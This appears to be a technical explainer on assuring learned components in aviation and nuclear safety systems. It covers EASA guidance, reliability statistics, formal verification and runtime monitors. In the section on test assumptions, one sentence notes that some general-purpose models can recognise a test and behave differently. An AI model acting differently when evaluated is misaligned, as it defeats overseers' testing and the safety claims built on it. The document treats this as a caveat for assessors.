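- Is the network accurate enough? Its errors on new images have to stay within the limits, and the results go back to the engineers responsible for the safety assessment.
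- Does training give consistent results? If five runs with different starting values gave average errors of 2.1, 2.2, 2.0, 2.3 and 6.5 pixels, the last would suggest an unreliable process, even if the company planned to use the first.
- Do small disturbances matter? A little camera noise should not move the corners much anywhere in the domain.
- How does the network cope with adverse conditions, such as fog at the edge of the permitted visibility?

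If a network fails its final test, the team may have to collect and label a new test set. Suppose the network does badly at airports with faded markings, so the team adds images of faded markings and retrains it. The team has now used the test set to change the network, and EASA warns that repeating the test after such a change may invalidate the set. This gives developers a reason to find problems before the final test, but also a reason not to look too closely at why a network failed. Assessors would do well to ask for the history of earlier tests.

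### Moving the network to the aircraft

The aircraft's computer is smaller than the data-centre computers that usually run the trained network, so engineers may remove some of the network's connections or store its parameters less precisely to make it fit. If the parameters range from −1 to 1 and each is stored as one of 256 values, rounding can change a parameter by up to about 0.004. One such change hardly matters, but a large network has millions of parameters, and together the changes could move a corner by several pixels.

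The developers therefore have to assess how each such change affects the network's behaviour and run the test images again on the converted version. They also have to show that it processes each image in time. At 120 km/h, an aircraft covers about 33 metres a second, so guidance that arrives half a second late is for a position about 17 metres behind the aircraft.

At this stage, engineers can again use a conventional standard, DO-178C, to show that the program carries out the network's arithmetic as designed. Finally, they verify the network and the surrounding conventional software together against the original requirements. For the landing aid, those include the 9-metre limit and withdrawing guidance when snow covers the runway.

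Learning assurance gives an assessor far more to examine than a single accuracy figure. But the applicant defines many of the acceptable levels, as in the automotive specification ISO/PAS 8800. Issue 2 doesn't specify how many images each box needs, or how much the network's output may change when the camera is noisy. So two applicants could follow the same process and produce networks of very different quality.

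### Explanations, pilots and the years in service

EASA asks for two kinds of explanation. Engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need technical detail about how inputs affect outputs, such as whether the network responds to the runway's edges or to a road that usually runs beside it. The pilot needs something simpler, such as an outline of the detected runway drawn over the camera picture, so the pilot can easily see when the network has picked a taxiway instead.

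The objectives on human factors cover how people and the AI share tasks, communicate and recover from mistakes. According to the September status paper, putting a person "in the loop" is not enough, because people may trust the output too much or too little. Developers also have to consider whether pilots will lose skills. A pilot who has used the outline for every landing for three years may be worse at judging an approach without it, and EASA would expect training to prevent this.

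Every application requires an ethics assessment, which includes questions about privacy and whether the AI uses more energy than a conventional system. Most of the assessment has little to do with safety, and it could be a significant burden for the makers of a small landing aid.

After approval, the operator's recordings let the manufacturer watch for declining performance, for example because airports have changed their markings or cameras have aged. They also help investigators after an accident. The network does not learn from these recordings in flight. To retrain it on them, the manufacturer has to work offline and put the new version through a controlled change process. EASA has a separate set of objectives for reducing the risk from the uncertainty that remains.

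### How the limits have moved

Issue 2 does not let applicants use the process for everything. The table compares its limits with those in the two later drafts.

| Subject | Issue 2, March 2024 | Later drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Criticality | No level A or B software; only level D for unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data | The NPA also caps criticality at first |
| Lower software levels | No reduction for learned components | Proposed Issue 3 allows a reduction of one level in some cases |
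| Learning in service | Not accepted | Not permitted under the NPA |
| Reinforcement learning | Left to a later issue | Covered in Proposed Issue 3 |
| Language models | Outside the present scope | Proposed Issue 3 admits them under strict limits |
| AI levels | 1 and 2 | Proposed Issue 3 adds level 3 |

The cap on criticality is the most important of these limits. EASA set it because operating experience is limited and there is no agreed way yet to meet some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels. The cap allows the example landing aid, which is at level C, but not the same network connected to an autopilot that lands in fog.

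Aviation engineers can sometimes give a component a lower level if an independent component backs it up. Issue 2 rules this out for learned components, even if the backup is conventional. Adelard's advice to the UK's nuclear regulator is less strict and would allow an AI trip that has a backup.

Proposed Issue 3 would relax this. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the draft's opening chapters, describes a new idea called net safety benefit. If AI makes flying safer overall, EASA could lower the AI's required level by one, though never for the most catastrophic failures. An EASA board would decide each case. The argument is attractive because refusing a system that prevents more accidents than it causes would lead to more deaths. But the evidence is hard to produce, because the applicant must estimate both the accidents avoided and the accidents the AI might cause.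 A lower level also means fewer checks on the AI, even though the estimate depends on its failure rate. The draft also allows for "shadow operations", in which a system runs on real flights to gather data that could make the estimate more reliable.

The same draft added reinforcement learning to the framework. In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error from rewards for good results. EASA (2026) says the draft completes the technical scope planned in the roadmap and extends to operations where the human user may not be present. Reinforcement learning usually has no fixed set of labelled examples, so the data checks described above would have to apply to the simulator and the rewards instead.

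EASA has been more cautious about language models. Issue 2 mentions them as a kind of hybrid AI to be addressed later. According to the blog post, the new draft provides a route for ready-made models, including language models, if their criticality is low and developers evaluate their performance carefully. It also excludes artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI able to do any task, because no one can certify it at present. EASA may change these terms in response to comments.

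EASA still bans learning in service. It told Halldale that under the NPA, updates must be made through controlled and documented changes, with monitoring to show when an update is needed.

### What MLEAP found about checking data

When EASA wrote the objectives, nobody knew how to demonstrate that several of them had been met. EASA therefore managed a two-year, EU-funded research project called Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP). It lists the project's members as Airbus Protect, the French measurement laboratory LNE and the French software company Numalis. They studied how well models generalise, whether data is complete and representative, and how robust algorithms and models are.

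Issue 2 draws on the project's interim results about data and lists four methods, each with a weakness that matters for a camera system like the landing aid.

| Method | What it does | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | Reduces each item to two or three numbers and plots them, so that gaps and clusters show up | Very different images can end up at the same point |
| Graph-based analysis | Counts how often combinations of features occur | Suits data with few features, not raw images |
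| Entropy-based analysis | Looks for complex regions that may need more examples | Misleads if developers measure the wrong elements |
| Sample-wise similarity | Compares two datasets, such as training and test data | Both datasets may have the same gap |

With the first method, it is also easy to confuse the two aims for data, completeness and representativeness. Issue 2 says the points should fill the plot evenly, which is a sensible test of completeness. But a representative dataset would normally be uneven, since most landings take place in ordinary conditions. A developer who evened out the plot by deleting ordinary images would improve the dataset's completeness by this test but make it less representative.

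EASA concludes from the project that developers have to judge a dataset's completeness case by case, using several methods and a great deal of expert work. Assessors therefore had no single score for deciding whether a dataset was good enough. The quality of the assurance depends on the experts, so a regulator needs its own specialists to question them. EASA expected the final report, which it has since published, to add more methods and criteria for choosing between them.

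### An industry standard that keeps slipping

In its objectives, EASA mostly tells applicants what to show, and it has been counting on an industry standard for more of the detail on how to show it. A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, a US-based engineering association, has been working on one since 2019, under the names ED-324 at EUROCAE and ARP6983 at SAE. If regulators recognise it, it could do for machine learning roughly what DO-178C does for conventional software.

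ED-324 is still a draft. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments in August and September 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE's slides from that August, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a target publication date of June 2026. By late October 2026, the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, gave the date as 31 December 2026. Documents with supporting information and worked examples are due in mid-2027.

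In mid-2027, the committee also plans to publish an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning. EASA's draft guidance on reinforcement learning is therefore ahead of the industry's, and applicants who want to use it will have to work out more of the evidence themselves.

### How the US approach compares

The FAA published its own roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. Like EASA's roadmap, it is a plan and not a regulation, and it has much less technical detail than EASA's concept papers. Both regulators separate models that have finished learning from those that continue to learn in service, and both want to begin with lower-risk uses. Both also intend to rely on industry standards, so the delay to ARP6983 affects American applicants too.

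EASA and the FAA differ in how they describe the relationship between people and AI. EASA writes of "human-AI teaming", with shared goals at level 2B. The FAA warns against treating AI as if it were a person and prefers to regard it as a tool for which people are responsible. The difference is partly in wording, since EASA also holds people responsible at levels 1 and 2. But if a manufacturer designs a system to negotiate tasks with a pilot, the FAA may question the concept before it looks at the evidence.

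American research has not resolved the technical problems either. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year project that ended in September 2024, describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify machine learning with confidence for uses such as flight control and collision avoidance.

### Has anyone approved a learned function?

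*EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, Waller's slides from November 2025, lists many applications that companies are developing, including software that spots other aircraft, runways and obstacles on delivery pads, and tools that help maintenance staff inspect aircraft and find faults. Issue 2 tests the guidance on examples from Daedalean and Boeing, the latter for automatic taxiing, but these examples are not approvals.

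Neither EASA's September 2026 status paper nor Waller's list identifies a learned function that EASA has approved for an aircraft. The German Aerospace Center's paper states that aviation has no certification process for AI-based systems yet. None of these sources is a register of approvals, so they could omit an approval that received little publicity, such as one for a minor function or for a function whose learned part had no safety role.

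The first clear approvals will probably be for systems that assist a pilot or a mechanic, because the guidance for those is the most mature. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at level 2 or 3A before 2035, and approvals at level 3B in 2050. EASA did not give these dates in its comments for the same article, and it has already published draft guidance for level 3.

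## How much reliability can testing demonstrate?

Testing can show that a frozen model fails less than once in 1,000 or even 10,000 demands, if engineers can easily generate realistic demands and tell right answers from wrong ones. It cannot show that a model meets the failure rates aviation regulators set for the most critical functions, because the tests would take hundreds of thousands of years. Earlier evidence about a component can reduce the number of tests needed, but there is usually little of it for learned components. A mathematical proof can cover more inputs than any test programme, but only for a property that someone can write down.

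### Counting tests without a failure

Suppose a component has a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of p, and the demands are independent. It handles one demand correctly with probability 1 − p, and n demands in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. An assessor who wants confidence C needs enough tests that a component with a pfd of p or worse would probably fail at least one of them. Its chance of passing them all must be no more than 1 − C:

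(1 − p)^n ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives the number of tests:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

Demonstrating a pfd of 0.001 with 95% confidence takes 2,995 failure-free tests (−2.9957 ÷ −0.0010005, rounded up). The number is roughly 3 divided by the pfd at 95% confidence, or 4.6 divided by the pfd at 99%.

An annex to IEC 61508 applies the same arithmetic to existing software, as Daniels and Tudor explain in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (2022). The annex is informative, meaning it sets no requirements. It uses the strict end of each safety integrity level (SIL).

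| Level | Pfd to show | Failure-free demands, 95% confidence | Failure-free demands, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 | 300 | 460 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 | 300,000 | 460,000 |

At 95% confidence, the formula also gives the 29 detections needed for the UK weld-inspection target. By the same calculation, the NRC's 27 pump tests support a failure probability of about 0.105 at best.

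Some of these test counts are practical. The thermal-margin network described earlier imitates a simulation that takes a minute per case, so one computer could run 30,000 comparisons in about three weeks. If the assessor accepts one failure, the number rises to about 47,000. The assessor has to set the number of allowed failures before testing starts, because a developer who can keep adding tests after each failure has more chances to pass by luck.

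### Why one failure in a billion hours is out of reach

For a function that runs continuously, engineers use a failure rate per hour instead of a pfd. At a constant rate λ, the chance of t hours without a failure is e^(−λt), so demonstrating that rate with confidence C takes −ln(1 − C) / λ hours of failure-free testing. Showing a rate of one failure in a billion hours at 95% confidence takes 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would still take about 340 years.

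In 1993, two papers argued that no known method could get around this problem. The first was *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli. Its target was ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this target would run for an average of 1.1 million years before its first failure.

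Butler and Finelli also considered whether engineers could extrapolate from a program's improvement as they remove its bugs. They took data from six experimental programs and projected the trend until each met the target. Finding the last bug that had to be removed to meet it would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

The second paper, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), used Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it with test results. An assessor who starts with no information and sees 1,000 hours without a failure should give even odds that the next 1,000 hours will also be free of failures. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours would therefore require a billion hours of testing without a failure.

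A strong initial belief would help, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that anyone could justify a strong enough one. If a company's development method has produced ten products and all of them met their reliability target, then with no other information, the probability that the eleventh will meet it is 11/12. The 1 in 12 chance that it won't is far too much doubt for a claim about one failure in a billion hours.

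Protection systems are easier to test than flight controls because they rarely have to act. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a day and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, testing to their extreme reliability target would take only about 1.3 years. They warned that slow systems usually need longer for each input and that someone also has to judge every answer.

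In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) rejected the common reading of their earlier work as setting a fixed limit, such as a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.0001. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence required. Faster computers had made long simulated test programmes feasible, but this made doubts about the test equipment more important. They noted that the protection system of a proposed UK reactor needed a pfd of one in a billion. At a tenth of a second per test, 100 computers could run the necessary 3 billion demands in about five weeks. But the result would be worthless if there were even a one in a million chance of a simulator flaw that hid the component's failures.

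### Counting what the assessor already knows

Conservative Bayesian inference addresses part of this problem. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gave an early version. Ordinary Bayesian statistics requires the assessor to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify those probabilities in detail. In the conservative version, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as "I am 90% confident that the probability of failure on demand is 0.0001 or lower". Many sets of probabilities are consistent with that statement, and the assessor uses the one that gives the least confidence after the tests.

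Suppose this assessor wants to show a pfd of 0.001. The worst case puts the 90% at exactly 0.0001 and the other 10% just above 0.001. A component with the lower pfd has a 92% chance of passing 830 tests in a row, and one with the higher pfd has a 44% chance. Multiplying by the initial beliefs gives 0.9 × 0.92 = 0.828 and 0.1 × 0.44 = 0.044. The first is 95% of the total, so 830 tests are enough.

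The table compares this example with results for self-driving cars from Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020). *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* examines how many miles a car must drive without a fatality to show that it is as safe as human drivers. The engineering goal is a pfd of 0.0001 for this example and a fatality rate one-hundredth that of human drivers for the cars.

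| Belief before testing | Tests to show a pfd of 0.001 | Miles to match human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Not used (classical count) | 2,995 | 275 million |
| 90% confident that the goal is met | 830 | 69 million |
| 10% confident that the goal is met | 5,710 | 476 million |

In the classical count, 95% confidence means an inadequate component would have at most a 5% chance of passing. In the other two rows, confidence is the assessor's probability that the component is good enough.

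The method cannot support a claim stricter than the initial goal, however many tests the component passes. Claims close to the goal also require many tests. An assessor who is 90% confident in a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.0001 would need about 75,000 tests to show a pfd of 0.00011, nearly three times as many as the classical method requires.

A single failure can greatly increase the amount of testing needed to demonstrate reliability. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculated how many demands would justify 99% confidence that the next 46 would all succeed. A standard, fully specified initial belief required 4,602 demands with no failures, while one conservative version required 46,861. With one failure, the totals rose to 9,229 and 52,320. Under some weaker initial beliefs,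 no amount of later success could make up for a single failure.

The main difficulty for learned components is justifying the 90% confidence. For conventional software, that confidence might come from careful design, code analysis and the record of similar products. Zhao and colleagues suggest that for a self-driving car it could come largely from simpler safety systems that do not use machine learning. That makes sense for the whole car, but it provides no evidence that the network itself is reliable. An assessor with only a good accuracy score and a clean training log would struggle to defend 90% confidence in a pfd of 0.0001.

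Developers can also reduce the initial burden by claiming less at first. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) gives the example of a new aircraft type with about 1,000 test flights. Those flights cannot support a claim about hundreds of millions of future flights, but with good evidence from development they might support one about a small fleet for six months. Experience from those six months would then support a larger claim for the next six. This approach would work less well for a reactor trip, which may face only one real demand a year.

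### What the numbers assume

All these calculations depend on four assumptions, and learned components put each of them under strain.

**The tests must resemble service.** Suppose the thermal-margin network fails on 1 in 100,000 ordinary demands but on 1 in 50 when coolant flow is low. If 1 test in 1,000 has low flow, the network's pfd in testing is about 0.00003, and it has a 40% chance of passing 30,000 tests. If 1 real demand in 50 has low flow, its pfd in service is about 0.0004, four times the limit that the tests appeared to support. This is distribution shift, and more tests of the same kind would not reveal it. In non-binding guidance, the Safety-Critical Systems Club (2022) therefore asks developers to ensure that the system tolerates inputs unlike those used in training. Some general-purpose models can also recognise a test and behave differently.

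**The demands must be independent.** A developer might take 300 sensor snapshots from each of 100 simulated accidents and report 30,000 tests. But if the network mishandles an accident, it is likely to get most of that accident's snapshots wrong. The evidence is then closer to that from 100 tests, which support a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of about 0.03 rather than 0.0001. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) accepts independence as reasonable when demands are rare and the software and its surroundings effectively reset between them, but warns that ignoring even slight correlation can lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

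*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) finds that if the assessor has any doubt about independence, the worst-case confidence rises at first as successes accumulate, but eventually falls towards zero. A very long run of successes could mean that the software is good, or that conditions have stayed easy. Testers would do better to vary the conditions than to extend the same run.

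**Testers must be able to tell whether each output is correct.** If 1 label in 1,000 is wrong, a set of 30,000 tests contains about 30 wrong labels. A perfect component would appear to fail about 30 times, and one that had learned the same mistakes would appear to pass. Some outputs are hard to judge even afterwards. If a self-driving car's safety monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may or may not have been necessary. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, and Salako and Muhammad point out that such reconstructions depend on the model used.

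The record must also distinguish missed hazards from false alarms. In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, after a single failure, an analysis that did not separate the two required only about a thousandth as much further failure-free operation as a more detailed analysis. The coarser analysis was too optimistic, even though the assessor was trying to be cautious.

**The component must not change.** Daniels and Tudor argue that any change to the software means testing must start again unless developers can justify keeping the old results, which is hard to do after retraining. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much an old version's record could support a new one. Suppose the old version of a car has driven 69 million miles without a fatality. If the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, the new version needs about 19 million miles of its own. At 80% confidence, it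 needs 170 million, more than the old version needed, because the assessor has no separate evidence that the new version meets the engineering goal.

Old evidence can also lose much of its value when only the surroundings change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that has driven through 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure and is about to operate in summer. Even with 90% confidence that summer was no more dangerous than winter, the winter record replaced only about 120 summer tests.

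Daniels and Tudor have a more basic objection to treating software failures as random. A program that counts its own runs in a 16-bit number could work correctly 65,535 times and fail on the next run, when the counter returns to zero. This objection is less serious for a frozen network that keeps no memory between inputs. Its output cannot depend on how many times it has run, so in this respect it suits statistical testing better than much conventional software. The program around the network could still have such a fault, and the conditions that produce its inputs can change.

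### What a test score guarantees

Machine-learning theory provides another kind of guarantee, called a generalisation bound, which is a limit on how far a model's error rate on new data is likely to differ from its error rate on the data developers already have. The bound assumes that both sets of data come from the same source, so it does not cover distribution shift.

The simplest case uses a test set that played no part in training. Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages, gives a margin of

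√(ln(2 / (1 − C)) / 2n)

For 100,000 samples and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.0043. Even if the model made no errors, the test would show only that its error rate was below about 0.4%, a bound roughly 40 times too high to demonstrate a pfd of 0.0001.

The failure-free count gives a much tighter bound from the same data. With no errors in 100,000 independent tests, it supports a pfd of 0.00003 at 95% confidence. The bound is tighter because it uses the fact that the model made no errors, while Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for any error rate, including 50%, where chance affects the score most. Reducing Hoeffding's margin to 0.0001 would take more than 180 million samples.

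An exact calculation also works when there are a few errors. With 10 errors in 100,000 tests, the upper limit on the error rate is about 0.00017, so the model would not meet a target of 0.0001, but this limit is still far tighter than Hoeffding's.

Bounds based on training data are weaker, because training selects a model that fits that data. One simple approach allows for every network that training could have produced. The early-warning trip network has 513 parameters. If each takes 32 bits, there are 2^16,416 possible networks, and the margin for 100,000 training examples grows to about 24 percentage points. With a million parameters, the margin exceeds 100 points, so the bound is uninformative. Researchers have derived tighter bounds, but EASA concedes that these are often still too loose for large networks. A fresh set of independent tests is much more useful for a safety claim.

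### What formal verification proves

Formal verification proves mathematically that a network has a stated property for every input in a given range. Unlike testing, it does not rely on a sample of inputs or require knowing how often each input will occur.

The best-known example is a version of ACAS Xu, a system that advises uncrewed aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Engineers had stored its advice in a table of about 2 gigabytes, which was too large for some aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate the table. Each network has five inputs, including the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and 300 units that can each be on or off, which allows 2^300 combinations, too many to check one by one.

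In 2017 researchers at Stanford University published Reluplex, a program that avoids checking most combinations of unit states by considering a unit's "on" and "off" states separately only when it has to. It treats the network as a set of equations and searches for an input that would break a given property. If no such input exists, the property is proved. The researchers tried ten properties, including that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. Reluplex proved several of them and found counterexamples to others, each a specific input that engineers can examine.

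Verification programs have since become much faster. Researchers have compared them every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. The best programs now settle most ACAS Xu problems within seconds, and the 2022 competition included an image classifier with about 138 million parameters.

These larger proofs usually cover much less of what matters for safety. A typical proof shows that changing the brightness of each pixel in one picture by a tiny amount never changes the network's answer. This rules out some failures on nearly identical pictures, but it does not rule out failures on the next picture the camera takes. Nobody can write an equation that describes every image containing a pedestrian, so nobody can prove that a network detects all pedestrians.

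Even a complete proof of the property above would cover only a single piece of advice from ACAS Xu, but avoiding a collision depends on several pieces of advice in sequence and on how both aircraft respond. The proof would also assume that the inputs are correct and that the aircraft's computer runs the network as the equations describe. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its environment, which may differ from the real product and environment.

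The thermal-margin network is a better candidate for proof than a pedestrian detector, because its inputs are physical quantities and engineers can state useful properties, such as the earlier one about rising power. Proving such a property would rule out one kind of error, and tests could then estimate how often others occur. The proof could also justify some confidence before those tests begin, but there is little basis for deciding how much. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false. Without such data, an assessor cannot easily say whether a proof justifies 90% confidence or only 60%.

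## When can a conventional monitor carry the safety claim?

A conventional runtime monitor can carry the safety claim for a learned component under four conditions. Engineers must be able to write down a safe limit that the monitor can check, the monitor must have enough time to react, a simple fallback must be able to keep the system safe, and the monitor must not depend on the same sensors and data as the learned component. The learned component operates until the monitor detects that a limit has been crossed, and then the fallback takes over. This design suits learned controllers better than learned detectors, because a simple rule can detect that a network has let the pressure in a tank rise too far, but not that a network has overlooked a pedestrian.

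### The simplex architecture

Engineers proposed the basic design, called the simplex architecture, in the 1990s as a safe way to try out new control software on critical equipment. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the principle with two programs that sort a list. One is fast but too complicated to verify, and the other is slow but proven correct. The computer runs the fast program, which may rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any. A checker then reads through the result once. If the list is out of order, or the fast program takes too long, the slow program does the sorting, so the final list is always correct even if the fast program is faulty.

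A controller's command is harder to check, because often nobody can say what the correct command would be. Sha's solution is to check only whether the fallback could still recover if the equipment carried out the command. The Boeing 777 uses a similar idea. Its sophisticated normal flight controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions where the secondary controller, based on simpler control laws from the 747, could keep it stable.

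*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) tests the design on an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a motor keeps correcting it. A network with 769 parameters balanced the rod, with a standard controller as the fallback. The researchers estimated the range of positions and speeds from which the fallback could bring the rod upright again, and defined an index that is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of that range. The monitor checks the index every 2 milliseconds. It switches to the fallback when the index reaches 1 and returns control to the network only when the index drops below 0.1, which keeps the controllers from repeatedly swapping. After a hard push, the fallback caught the rod and the network then resumed control.

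Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee has a gap, because a single bad command could throw the rod beyond recovery before the next check. A stricter monitor would predict the effect of each command first, but they left this prediction out because computing time was limited and their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious. The problem never occurred in their tests, which demonstrate the mechanism but do not establish a probability of failure on demand.

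### ASTM F3269 and the time to react

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) develops the same idea for aviation under the name "runtime assurance". It is a voluntary industry standard, written mainly for uncrewed aircraft. Its architecture surrounds the unqualified function with conventionally qualified parts: an input manager that checks the data, a safety monitor, a switch, and one or more fallback "recovery functions".

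The monitor uses an outer limit that the system must never cross and an inner limit at which the fallback takes over. The gap between them has to allow for every delay, from reading the sensor to completing the recovery.

Suppose a frozen model takes over the heaters and spray that control pressure in the reactor described in the first section, with the old control system as its fallback. The reactor trip stays as it is. The normal pressure is 2,235 psi, and the outer limit is 2,335 psi, where the relief valves open. The other numbers here are illustrative. With the heaters fully on, the pressure rises by 4 psi a second. The monitor and switch take half a second, which adds 2 psi. The fallback then takes 10 seconds to slow the rise steadily to a stop, which adds another 20 psi. Allowing 8 psi for measurement error, the fallback has to take over 30 psi below the outer limit, at 2,305 psi.

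That leaves the model 70 psi of room above normal pressure. If more powerful heaters could raise the pressure by 20 psi a second, the gap would have to be 118 psi and the inner limit would be 2,217 psi, which is below normal pressure. The fallback would then always be in control, so the model would serve no purpose.

ASTM also requires designers to work out where the protection applies. The learned component may operate only where a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a fallback can deal with it. For example, a delivery drone's monitor might need satellite positioning, which is available along 95% of a route, and its fallback might be a parachute, which is safe over the 80% with nobody below. Both are usable on between 75% and 80% of the route, and the drone may use its learned component only there.

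With a conventional monitor, the software that has to be qualified is simpler, but the required assurance level stays the same. *ASTM F3269*, an account by Nagarajan, Kannan and other members of the group that revised the standard, explains that the monitor, switch and fallback need the same level that the learned function would have needed. If a failure could be catastrophic, all three must meet the strictest level.

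In return, the standard is meant to let developers update the unqualified function after certification with little further approval work. This would be useful for learned components, which normally need all their tests repeated after retraining. But a retrained model may cross the limit more often, or fail in situations where the monitor is weaker, so some retesting of the whole system is still sensible. EASA's current guidance is stricter and gives a learned component no credit for a conventional backup.

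### Adelard's three monitors

Adelard's 2026 advice to the UK nuclear regulator divides the monitor's job into three parts. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) used the same division in templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems. The table applies the division to the pressure controller.

| Monitor | What it checks | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Whether conditions are within the operational design domain | Is the plant at full power, as in the training data? | Easy with a few measurements, hard with images |
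| Health | The learned component's internal state | Is the network's confidence value normal? | The value usually comes from the component under suspicion |
| Behaviour | The outputs or their effects | Is the pressure below 2,305 psi? | Overlooks wrong outputs that stay within the limit |

Adelard wants normal operation to stay inside two larger regions. The hazard analysis defines the safe region, where the plant is safe. The supplier's specifications and tests define the effective region, where the learned component performs well. The safe region can have a sharp boundary, such as a pressure limit, but the effective region usually does not, because a network can fail at isolated points inside it. A conventional monitor can therefore support a claim that the plant stays safe much more easily than a claim that the network performs well.

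Adelard doubts that a conventional system could usually take over what the AI was doing, and expects most handovers to go to a person. This is less of an obstacle if the fallback only has to reach a safe state. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the fallback in a simplex design need not match the learned controller's functions. A drone that finds its own way through a city can have a fallback that only lands. A car on a motorway is a harder case, because stopping in a traffic lane is also dangerous.

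### False alarms and limits that are too tight

A monitor that checks the pressure ten times a second makes 864,000 checks a day. If each check has a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, the monitor will raise a false alarm on most days. Operators might barely notice if the fallback is the old pressure controller, but the plant could hardly run if the fallback is a reactor trip. Requiring three bad readings in a row would remove most alarms caused by brief noise, but would delay the reaction by 0.2 seconds. ASTM recommends that designers specify an acceptable false alarm rate and set the inner limit accordingly.

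Nesti and colleagues faced this trade-off in a second experiment, with a small rover in a corridor about two metres wide. Their monitor slows the rover as it approaches an obstacle and finally stops it. When they threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor ordered a stop within 100 milliseconds. But they made the safety zones at the sides smaller, because wider ones would have caused many unnecessary stops. They considered this acceptable partly because the network could not command more than 1 metre per second. That reasoning relies on a property of the network, which the monitor is supposed to guard against. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's commanded speed, the rover still finished the course safely, but they reported only one run.

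A conventional monitor's limit can make the learned part pointless, as in the case of the thermal-margin network. The network is accurate enough to trip the reactor at an estimated ratio of 1.35, just above the safety limit of 1.30. If the monitor used a simplified conventional formula that can be wrong by 0.20, it would have to trip at 1.50 to be safe. The plant could then never operate between 1.35 and 1.50, the range the network was trained to make usable. Loosening the monitor's limit would make the safety claim depend on the network again.

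The monitor works for the pressure controller because the model's task (smooth control) differs from the safety property (a maximum pressure). The thermal-margin network has no such separation, because its task is to detect the safety limit itself. In a system like the pressure controller, the monitor performs the safety function, so the design can also reduce the learned component's usage level under ISO/IEC TR 5469.

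### Why the two fail together

Suppose a learned channel fails on 1% of demands and its monitor fails on 0.1%. If the failures were independent, both would fail on 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001 of demands, or 1 in 100,000. But some demands are hard for both. For example, glare might cause errors in a camera network and also weaken the monitor's optical sensor. In this table, 1% of demands are hard.

| Type of demand | Share of demands | Learned channel fails | Monitor misses | Joint failures per 100,000 demands |
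|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1% | 90% | 5% | 45 |
| Other | 99% | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.05 |
| All | 100% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 45 |

The averages are almost the same as before, but joint failures are 45 times as common, even though failures are independent within each type of demand. When the learned channel fails, the demand is probably a hard one, so the monitor is also more likely to miss.

Eckhardt and Lee put this idea into a mathematical model in 1985. They gave each demand a difficulty, θ, which is the chance that a program written for the task will fail on it. If two programs come from similar development processes, and so have the same difficulties, the chance that both fail is

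p² + Var(θ)

where p is the average failure probability and Var(θ), the variance, measures how much difficulty differs between demands. Since a variance is never negative, the result can't be better than independence. It equals independence only if all demands are equally hard.

In 1989 Littlewood and Miller extended the model to programs that come from different processes and find different demands hard:

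p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive when the same demands tend to be hard for both. In the example, it is about 0.00044, far larger than the 0.00001 expected under independence. In *Architecture, Arguments, Confidence*, Rushby applies the same reasoning to a system and its monitor, and notes that the covariance is hard to estimate.

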